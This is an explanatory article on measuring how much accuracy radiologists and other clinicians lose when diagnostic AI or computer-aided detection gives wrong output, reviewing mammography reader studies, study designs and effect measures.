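# How much accuracy clinicians lose when diagnostic AI is wrong

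## How the accuracy loss is measured

Diagnostic AI is software that examines a medical image, a heart tracing or a written account of a patient and returns a finding, a risk score or a diagnosis. In most uses, a clinician sees the output before deciding and so has a chance to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tried to measure how often wrong output instead leads clinicians to a wrong answer on cases they would have got right alone.

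In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

The loss is probably smaller than the 60-point difference between those figures. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without the supposed AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. So nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled mammograms the inexperienced readers would have got right on their own.

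Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) defines a commission error as following incorrect advice. For example, a radiologist might recall a healthy woman because software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no prompt or a false all-clear, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked.

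### Reader studies and reference standards

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without an aid, and experimenters score their interpretations against known answers. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes reader studies from surveys of whether clinicians like a product, because readers must perform a specified clinical task and give an answer that someone can score.

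The unaided baseline is the readers' accuracy without the AI, and studies usually measure it in one of two ways. In one, readers commit to an answer, then immediately see the AI output and can revise. In the other, readers go through the cases in two separate sessions, one with the AI output on screen from the start and one without it. Readers who have already recorded an answer may be harder to mislead than those who see the AI's answer first, so the two designs may give different losses.

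Readers who see the same cases in separate sessions may remember them. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection software, recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases, and random assignment of readers, cases and sessions. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a chest X-ray experiment with three radiologists, left at least two weeks between sessions and had every reader do the aided session first. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) left six weeks and put the unaided session first. If readers improve with practice, putting the aided session first raises the unaided baseline and exaggerates any accuracy loss, while putting it second hides some of the loss.

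Reader studies also differ from ordinary clinical work. Petrick and colleagues note that readers often see only the image, without the patient's history or other tests, and that the disease is often far more common in the case set than in a clinic. Experimenters accept this because they want to isolate the effect of the aid. The difference between aided and unaided accuracy is therefore more reliable than either figure alone, though the artificial setting may affect the difference too.

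The known answer, or reference standard, is the one that the experimenters treat as correct when they score the readers and the AI. It may be a biopsy result or the judgment of an expert panel, which other experts may dispute. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used two years of follow-up to classify each woman as healthy or as having cancer.

Even with an agreed reference standard, researchers must decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with radiology residents, merged the five BI-RADS categories into three groups: benign (1 and 2), intermediate (3) and malignant (4 and 5). A resident who chose 4 for a mammogram whose reference category was 5 was scored as correct, but the same answer would be an error under a rule that required the exact category. Two experiments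 can therefore report different losses from the same behaviour. The number of options also matters, because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer.

### Planted and natural errors

A wrong-AI case is one where the AI's output disagrees with the reference standard. Experimenters either insert wrong outputs on purpose (planted errors) or run a working system and collect its own mistakes (natural errors). Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in the AI output for 12 of 40 mammograms. The chest X-ray researchers also planted errors, drawing the "AI" boxes by hand to imitate a system with 80% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used natural errors from the output of a commercial product.

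Experimenters who plant wrong advice can control which cases receive it. Goddard tested 26 British general practitioners on 20 prescribing scenarios and attached wrong advice to 30% of the scenarios, chosen at random in equal proportions from the harder and easier ones. The scenarios with wrong advice were therefore no harder, on average, than the rest. When a study instead uses the natural errors of a working system, those errors may well fall on blurred, unusual or borderline images that people also find hard, so accuracy on those cases will be low even without the AI.

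Planting errors makes a study less realistic. An experimenter can put a wrong label on a case that no working system would get wrong, and readers may reject it easily. The error rate is artificial too. Sánchez (2026) remarks in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the rate of systems in clinical use. It is not obvious which way this shifts the result. Readers who notice many errors may grow wary, and a real system that is nearly always right may make them less vigilant than a simulated one does.

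Natural errors are realistic but scarce. If a system is right on 95% of cases, a set of 200 includes only ten that it gets wrong, and a percentage based on ten cases is very uncertain. Researchers could add more cases that the system got wrong, but FDA advises manufacturers not to select cases by the device's performance. That advice is sensible when the purpose is to estimate the device's overall benefit. However, a study that follows it will usually have too few wrong-AI cases to show much about how clinicians perform on them.

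### Three comparisons behind "the drop"

Papers use the word "drop", or something like it, for three different comparisons.

One sets wrong advice against no advice on the same cases. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, a difference of 32 points. The comparison can also come out at zero. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the most experienced readers rated 63.3% of the brain scans with false AI marks as unremarkable, and they had rated exactly the same share that way without the marks. This comparison yields the wrong-advice loss:

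wrong-advice loss = unaided accuracy on wrong-AI cases − accuracy on those cases with the AI output shown

Another comparison sets wrong advice against right advice, on different cases. The opening figures are of this sort, and what they give is the right-wrong gap:

right-wrong gap = accuracy when the AI is right − accuracy when the AI is wrong

Measuring the gap between readers' accuracy with correct and incorrect AI advice doesn't require an unaided session, so the experiment is cheaper and shorter. The gap shows how closely accuracy follows the quality of the advice, but not how accurate the readers would have been without AI.

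The remaining comparison is between groups of people. Sánchez reports a trial that randomized 44 physicians to receive either error-free suggestions from a language model or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. Randomization makes the groups alike, but the difference in their average scores doesn't isolate the wrong-advice loss. Half the cases carried no error, which dilutes the effect. If wrong advice lowers scores by 30 points on three cases and has no effect on the others, the average over all six falls by only 15. The control group also received right advice rather than none, so the difference includes whatever that advice added. The difference may therefore be larger or smaller than the wrong-advice loss.

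The rate of switches from right to wrong answers depends on which cases are counted. In Goddard's experiment, doctors answered each scenario before and after seeing the advice, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. Only 30% of the cases carried wrong advice, so if all the switches happened in those cases, the rate among them was about 17%. Over the same 520 answers, total accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

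The breast-imaging simulation used another rule, counting a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A match does not prove that the AI influenced the answer, because some residents might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can estimate how many would have done so only by having residents read the same case unaided or by including a comparable group that gets no advice.

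### A 10-point loss and a 35-point gap

The loss and the gap can differ greatly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of readers interprets 100 cases twice, and the AI is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

| Readers' accuracy | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 75% | 60% | 72% |
| With AI | 85% | 50% | 78% |

The wrong-advice loss is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The right-wrong gap is 85 − 50 = 35 points. Nothing about the readers differs between the two calculations. The extra 25 points have two sources: right advice lifted accuracy by 10 points on the cases where the AI was right, and those cases were 15 points easier to begin with. In general:

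right-wrong gap = wrong-advice loss + gain from right advice + difference in unaided accuracy between the two sets of cases

Assigning the errors at random removes the last term, on average, but the gain from correct advice remains, so the gap will still usually exceed the loss. The gap could be smaller than the loss only if correct advice helped little or the AI failed mainly on cases that people find easy.

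The table also shows that readers can lose accuracy when the AI is wrong and still benefit from it overall. These readers do 6 points better with the AI than without it because it is right four times as often as it is wrong. If it were wrong on half the cases and the readers reacted to it in the same way, there would be no overall benefit.

The mammography experiment did not measure readers' accuracy without AI, so their loss from wrong advice cannot be calculated. The inexperienced readers rated about 20% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. If they would have rated 50% of them correctly alone, the loss was about 30 points; if 35%, about 15. Accounts of the experiment often omit this limitation. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release from the journal's publisher, reports that accuracy "fell to less than 20%", which suggests a before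 and an after. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes accuracy collapsing "despite the underlying images being identical", but the experiment compared different images, 12 with a wrong suggestion and 28 with a right one.

### Percentage points, relative risk and odds ratio

The same loss can look large or small depending on how it is calculated. In the earlier example of 20 cases where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, which is an absolute loss of 10 percentage points or a relative loss of about 17%.

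Suppose readers diagnose 60% of cases correctly alone and 50% when the AI is wrong. The difference is 10 percentage points. Relative risk is one probability divided by another. For correct answers it is 50/60, or 0.83, a 17% fall. For wrong answers it is 50/40, or 1.25, a 25% rise. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. The odds of a wrong answer go from 40/60 to 50/50, so the odds ratio is 1.5, a 50% rise in the odds of an error. A paper could truthfully report the result in any of these four ways.

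The measures also diverge as the unaided baseline changes. The comparison below shows the example alongside another invented group that loses the same 10 points from a higher baseline.

| Measure | 60% falls to 50% | 95% falls to 85% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss in percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 17% | 11% |
| Relative risk of a wrong answer | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Odds ratio for a wrong answer | 1.5 | 3.4 |

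The odds ratio makes better readers look far more vulnerable to wrong AI advice than weaker readers, but the share of correct answers lost makes them look slightly less vulnerable.

Writers sometimes confuse the scales in print. Diagnostic Imaging called the difference between 79.7% and 19.8% a "nearly 60 percent decrease", but it is a difference of 60 percentage points, or 75% in relative terms. Sánchez gives all three measures for a Polish colonoscopy study, which examined how doctors performed without AI after it had come into routine use, not how they responded to wrong output. The share of unaided colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms. The odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, which could be misread as a 31% fall in the share.

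## Cancers missed by early mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on an image. The FDA approved the first system for mammography in 1998, before deep learning. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

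The software marked areas of a digitised mammogram that might be a tumour or a cluster of calcium specks. These marks, called prompts, did not include a diagnosis. Readers were supposed to study the films first, then look at the prompts and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Most of the software's marks were false. One early system, R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks on each woman's set of films. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic view of the benefit of computer-aided detection, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. *Screening mammograms* (2006), an evaluation in clinical practice, found that the software correctly marked 86 of 113 cancers (76%) and missed the other 27.

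Readers may be more likely to miss a cancer that the software leaves unmarked than if they had read the same films without it, although R2's labelling stated that the potential for missing lesions was no greater with the device. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, suggest two possible reasons. Readers may search a mammogram less thoroughly when it has no prompts. They may also notice something ambiguous and take the lack of a prompt as a sign that it is benign, which means using CAD to classify what they have found, a use its makers never intended.

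Some reliance on a missing prompt is reasonable. Suppose the software puts no prompts on the mammograms of 20% of healthy women but only 10% of women with cancer. Of 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, about 200 will have no prompts, and on average 0.5 of those 200 will have cancer. Their risk is therefore 0.25% instead of 0.5%, which is not low enough to justify reading their mammograms carelessly.

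### Recall of unmarked cancers

Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know how often readers fail when CAD has failed. An earlier British trial of R2 ImageChecker included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases that included more. Thirty of the cases had cancer. CAD had marked 10 of these cancers correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong area on 11, and placed no prompts on 9. The errors were real ones made by the software, but the researchers had deliberately selected cases that contained them.

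Twenty readers from British screening centres interpreted the set with the CAD output. They recalled 52% of the cancers, whereas readers using CAD in the earlier trial had recalled 76%. The new cancers might have been harder to identify, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to interpret the same films without CAD.

| CAD output on the cancer | Cancers | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Difference (points) |
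|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No prompt | 9 | 46% | 21% | 25 |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| Correct prompt | 10 | 90% | 81% | 9 |

Readers with CAD found fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. The difference was smaller for wrongly marked cancers, possibly because the scoring counted any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even when a false prompt led to it.

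Different people read the mammograms under the two conditions, which weakens the comparison. Alberdi and colleagues would have preferred to assign readers at random, but they designed the unaided experiment only after seeing the first result. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, describe the readers as missing cancers "they had read correctly unaided", but no reader in these experiments saw the cancers both with and without the software.

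The unaided group may have been more willing to recall women in general. It recalled more of the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. It also recalled 12% of the healthy women whose films had no prompts, compared with 6% in the CAD group. Some of its recalls may also have been lucky. Six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one cancer and four recalled another, while none of the 20 readers with CAD recalled either. Yet when six senior readers later reviewed the films, knowing where each cancer was, they put both among the cancers that hardly anyone would recall.

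A rough correction treats the nine-point difference on correctly marked cancers as a difference between the groups and subtracts it, leaving a loss of 16 points on unmarked cancers and 4 on wrongly marked ones. This understates the harm from CAD if having the software made readers less careful with every mammogram. But the correction may also be too small, because correct prompts may have helped the CAD group and hidden part of the difference between the groups, and readers who find nearly all of the easy cancers have little room to differ on them. Formal qualifications probably don't explain the result, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with only six of the 19 without it.

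The number of cancers is also small. Alberdi and colleagues concluded from the senior readers' judgments that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the difference on unmarked cancers was 21 points (54% against 33%), but only five unmarked cancers remained.

The readers with CAD had another disadvantage. They had all taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers without prompts and 6 to 11 healthy cases without prompts. In the new set, nine of the 27 cases without prompts were cancers. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, so that they would use CAD as they had before. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial. The experiment therefore measures what happens when software suddenly performs worse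 than its users expect. It is a poorer guide to ordinary screening, where a case without prompts is rarely a cancer, so readers have better grounds for trusting a missing prompt and perhaps less reason to stay alert.

### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

The earlier trial, run by Taylor and colleagues, avoids the problem of different groups because each of its 50 readers interpreted all 180 cases both with and without CAD, at least a week apart and in random order. They found that CAD had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether gains for some readers had cancelled out losses for others.

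They gave each of the 60 cancers a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They gave each reader a score for discriminating ability, also measured without CAD:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, on a scale where 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means reading perfectly. The researchers then fitted two regression models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it, to estimate the probability of recalling a cancer from the reader's score and the cancer's score. The difference between the two probabilities was the estimated effect of CAD for any combination of reader and cancer.

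The researchers used the estimates to divide the readers at 0.65 and the cancers at the point where half the readers missed them, then applied those divisions to the raw data. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points with CAD (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

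The 14.5-point loss on difficult cancers comes from only 89 readings. Without CAD, the six readers recalled the cancer in 36 of these, or 40%. The loss amounts to about 13 fewer recalls and lowers their rate to roughly 26%, slightly below the 29% that the other readers achieved unaided. The 1.6-point gain on easier cancers comes from nearly 2,000 readings and amounts to about 32 extra recalls.

Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and there are two reasons to doubt the size of the loss. They chose the dividing lines after looking at where the effects were largest, so the confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. They also selected the six readers for high scores without CAD. Some high scores are partly luck, so those readers would tend to do worse on another reading with or without CAD. The researchers think this regression towards the mean had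 little influence, because discriminating ability did not correlate significantly with unaided sensitivity. That result is only partly reassuring, because the p-value was 0.08 and the six had done better than the others on the same difficult cancers where they later did worse.

This loss is also not entirely due to wrong advice, because CAD had correctly marked four of the 15 difficult cancers. When the researchers divided the cancers by whether the prompts were right, they found no significant effect on the six readers for either group of cancers. The estimates do not clearly show that missing prompts caused the loss.

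This result appears to contradict most experiments, which find that experienced readers lose less accuracy from wrong advice. But Povyakalo and colleagues measured readers' performance on the test, not their years of practice. A plausible explanation for their finding is that when CAD fails to mark a difficult cancer, it can mislead only readers who would have found that cancer on their own, since the others would have missed it anyway.

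In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer, meaning one that appears between screening rounds. CAD marked only 16 of the 31 cancer sites, but the radiologists still recalled more of the cancers with it (42.1%) than without it (32.2%). They also recalled more of the women without cancer (23.9% against 16.9%), so part of the gain probably came from a greater willingness to recall anyone.

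### CAD in routine screening

Studies of routine screening include far more women, but they measure the average effect of having CAD. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared 43 American mammography facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. They measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The area was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, which Roy and colleagues cite as evidence of harm across a population.

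Most of the harm was from false alarms. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after they introduced CAD. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 cancers, so the rise could be due to chance. The lower area under the curve is therefore poor evidence that CAD made radiologists miss cancers. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in sensitivity.

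Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists interpreted between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, and specificity was almost identical. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, however, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Their odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD versus without it was 0.53, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.97.

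Of the population results, this one looks most like a loss of accuracy from missing prompts, a possibility that Lehman and colleagues raise. They also advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup. The radiologists read different women's mammograms with and without CAD, and may have used CAD more often for the difficult ones. Half of them used it for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the unaided figure depends on a small part of their work.

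None of these averages separates the cancers that CAD marked from those it missed. The two groups combine as follows:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × gain on those) − (share missed × loss on those)

If CAD misses a quarter of cancers, as it did in *Screening mammograms*, a 24-point loss on those cancers would lower the overall result by 6 points. An 8-point gain on the other three quarters would cancel that loss exactly. An average effect of zero is therefore consistent with a loss on missed cancers about as large as the one Alberdi and colleagues measured, or with no effect at all. Assuming CAD caused the whole 6.3-point difference among Lehman's 107 radiologists, the loss on missed cancers would be about 25 points if correct prompts had no effect, and larger if they helped.

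*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomized trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it does not show how one reader would have done without CAD.

Patient Care Online describes a study by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. They identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when reading alone and 62% with CAD. These similar averages hide an effect reported by Lehman and colleagues, who cite the same study: the radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked.

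## Mammograms with planted wrong AI ratings

Computer-aided detection software marked places on a mammogram for the radiologist to judge. Later software can also rate how suspicious a breast looks, and a wrong rating may mislead even a radiologist who has already found the lesion. Experimenters usually express these ratings on the BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) scale.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
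|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete assessment | More imaging |
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer) | Repeat imaging, often after six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer (at least a 95% chance) | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

A change from 3 to 4 on the scale usually means a biopsy, while a change from 1 to 2, or from 4 to 5, makes little immediate difference to the woman. Experimenters who count only the exact category as correct treat all of these mistakes as equally serious.

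### The Cologne experiment

Dratsch and colleagues showed each of 27 radiologists 50 mammograms in an interface that imitated a working AI product. The suggested category was always right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40. Diagnostic Imaging gives the size of each group of radiologists and its average experience with mammograms.

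| Group | Readers | Experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Right-wrong gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Without an unaided baseline, these gaps don't measure how much accuracy readers lost because of the AI. It is also hard to tell whether experience reduced the loss. The groups scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, but the very experienced readers scored more than twice as high as the inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Experience may have protected them from wrong advice, or they may just be better at rating mammograms. If, for example, the very experienced readers would have scored 70% alone on the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms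 and the inexperienced readers 45%, both groups would have lost about 25 points.

The percentages for wrong suggestions are also based on few mammograms. On average, the inexperienced readers rated between two and three of the 12 correctly, and the very experienced readers between five and six. There were only five very experienced readers, and two of the groups had little practice. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), the inexperienced group averaged 2.8 years of experience, so "inexperienced" here means fairly new to mammography but not to medicine.

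A reader who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 test mammograms. The inexperienced group was right on about 62% and the moderately experienced group on about 64%, so these readers lost accuracy by rejecting right suggestions as well as by accepting wrong ones. The very experienced group scored about 71%, barely better than the fake AI.

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only mammograms with standard BI-RADS ratings and had not examined other influences on the readers' assessments. Their abstract doesn't list the categories available to readers or give the distance between the wrong suggestions and the right answers, and both affect how to interpret the 19.8% figure. With five categories, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A suggestion one category from the right answer is also easier to believe than one three categories away,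 and perhaps less harmful.

According to the abstract, when the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced readers followed it more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, such errors would lead to unnecessary tests and biopsies. Low confidence may be part of the reason, since the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill with BI-RADS a median of two.

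Readers rated roughly 20 to 45% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some later papers misreport this main result. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, for example, write that readers incorrectly followed the AI in 20 to 45% of cases.

### Smaller errors, with explanations

Dratsch and two of his co-authors also took part in a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), which describes its planted errors in more detail. In it, 92 radiologists rated each breast separately on 15 mammograms, giving 2,760 ratings. The radiologists could choose categories 1 to 5. The researchers left out category 0 because they wanted a complete assessment, and category 6 because it depends on a biopsy. They also used no breasts whose correct category was 1, since doctors treat 1 and 2 alike.

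The AI's suggestion was wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Six of these suggestions were one category off and two were two categories off; half were too high and half too low. Readers were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, a 50-point gap even though most of the wrong suggestions were only one category off. The larger AI errors did not make readers more cautious either, since the readers' own errors were largest for the two breasts where the AI was two categories off.

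AI ratings that were too low influenced readers more than ratings that were too high. When the AI rated a breast too low, readers did the same 73% of the time, compared with 58% when it rated a breast too high. There were only four breasts of each kind, so the difference could easily be due to the particular images.

The pilot had no proper unaided arm. Readers had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. They were right 65% of the time when they looked at it and 61% when they did not. The 61% is a poor baseline because readers chose when to skip the suggestion, and most of their correct answers without it were for clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts. Still, it suggests that radiologists often miss the exact category on their own. If they would also have scored 61% unaided on the eight breasts the AI rated wrongly, the loss from wrong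 advice would be 33 points instead of 50.

When readers disagreed with the AI's suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. This is less surprising given that the AI was right about 22 of the 30 breasts, and any disagreement with a correct suggestion is an error.

Dratsch told RSNA that teaching users how a system produces its results could reduce automation bias. In the pilot, which tested a similar idea, some readers could open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and some could also see a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the rating. In a second part of the study, readers watched either no video or one about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected the readers' errors.

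That is weak evidence that explanations don't work. The pilot split 92 readers into seven groups of about 13, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they did not show how any real system reached its answer. Readers opened the feature chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where it was available, so the researchers learned little about what happens when people study one.

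Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that average error didn't differ significantly with mammography experience either, which seems to conflict with the Cologne result. But more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the pilot may have included too few experts to show a difference.

### BI-RADS ratings and management decisions

Radiologists also recommend the next step, and wrong AI advice may affect that recommendation differently from the rating. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scored the two separately. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two breast radiologists checked. The cases were written reports without images, so the residents did not have to find abnormalities themselves. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a sentence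 interpreting it.

Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two sets, so that each resident saw only one version of any case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

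| Residents and task | Correct with right estimate | Correct with wrong estimate | Right-wrong gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early-stage, BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% | 19 |
| Early-stage, management | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 |
| Advanced, BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% | 3 |
| Advanced, management | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 |

This experiment had no unaided arm, but its design gives more information about the loss than the Cologne experiment does. The same 15 cases appeared with both right and wrong estimates, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap in accuracy. The loss can be no larger than that gap unless right estimates made the residents less accurate. For early-stage residents, the loss is therefore at most about 19 points on BI-RADS and 32 on management, before allowing for chance. For advanced residents, the limit is close to zero, although the confidence intervals extend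 to about 14 points on BI-RADS and 11 on management.

Results for BI-RADS scoring and management recommendations differ most for the cancers. When the AI's estimate was right, early-stage residents put only 11 of 25 responses in the malignant group (BI-RADS 4 or 5) but recommended the correct management in 23. When the estimate was wrong, those numbers fell to 4 and 12.

The researchers' explanation for the larger fall in management accuracy among early-stage residents conflicts with their own totals, though this does not affect the fall itself. They suggest that residents often recognised the right category but gave up their own judgment when deciding what to do. They report that 19.4% of the correct BI-RADS ratings made under wrong advice came with wrong management, and that the reverse occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. But under wrong advice the residents gave 101 correct management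 answers and only 93 correct BI-RADS ratings, so right management with a wrong rating must have been more common than wrong management with a right rating.

Advanced residents seem to have noticed when the estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in it was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. Some of the planted errors may have been obvious to anyone who could interpret the written findings. A resident looking at an ambiguous image would have less basis for doubting the AI. The residents also answered online, anonymously and unsupervised, so some may have looked things up.

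### Experiments with an unaided reading

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated mammograms alone and then again with AI. The AI changed the final category in 9.7% of readings. That figure combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much accuracy residents lost when the AI was wrong, but it means the AI could have made at most 9.7% of all ratings worse. When residents changed a rating, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as greater trust in the AI. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason they gave.

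Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists read mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, first alone and then with a commercial AI. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman.

With the AI, the clinicians recalled 284 of the cancers instead of 307, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without the AI and recalled 16 that they had missed without it. They also cleared 326 of the healthy women instead of 255, which raised specificity from 67% to 86%. Overall, the share of correct decisions rose from 74% to 80%.

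These figures are averages over right and wrong AI output, and the paper does not report accuracy separately for the AI's errors. Its totals do put an upper limit on the loss for cancers the AI missed. At its preset threshold, the AI missed 118 cancers. If all 39 lost cancers were among those 118 and none of the 16 gained ones were, the loss from wrong advice would be 33 percentage points. It would be smaller if the AI had flagged some of the lost cancers.

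After seeing the AI's output, the readers changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 were wrong. Nearly all were for findings the reader had first rated 3 on a five-point scale similar to BI-RADS. Readers seldom changed a finding to negative if they had rated it 4 or 5.

Part of the problem was that the AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, but here 118 of the 482 women it cleared had the disease. The readers did not know the proportion of cancers, although their high recall rate without the AI suggests they sensed it was unusual.

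*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly how much accuracy readers lose when a modern breast AI is wrong. In this eye-tracking experiment, ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience saw their median sensitivity fall by 32 points on cancers that the AI had missed. The errors came from a commercial product, and the researchers deliberately included them in almost half of the 60 cases, with 14 missed cancers and 14 healthy women with false prompts.

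The readers did better with the false prompts. Their median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong-advice loss was minus 18 points. One possible reason is that readers took low suspicion scores as reassurance, in which case some of these "false positives" were roughly right. The software displayed a prompt whenever its score reached 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with three prompts, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, and two did so with it.

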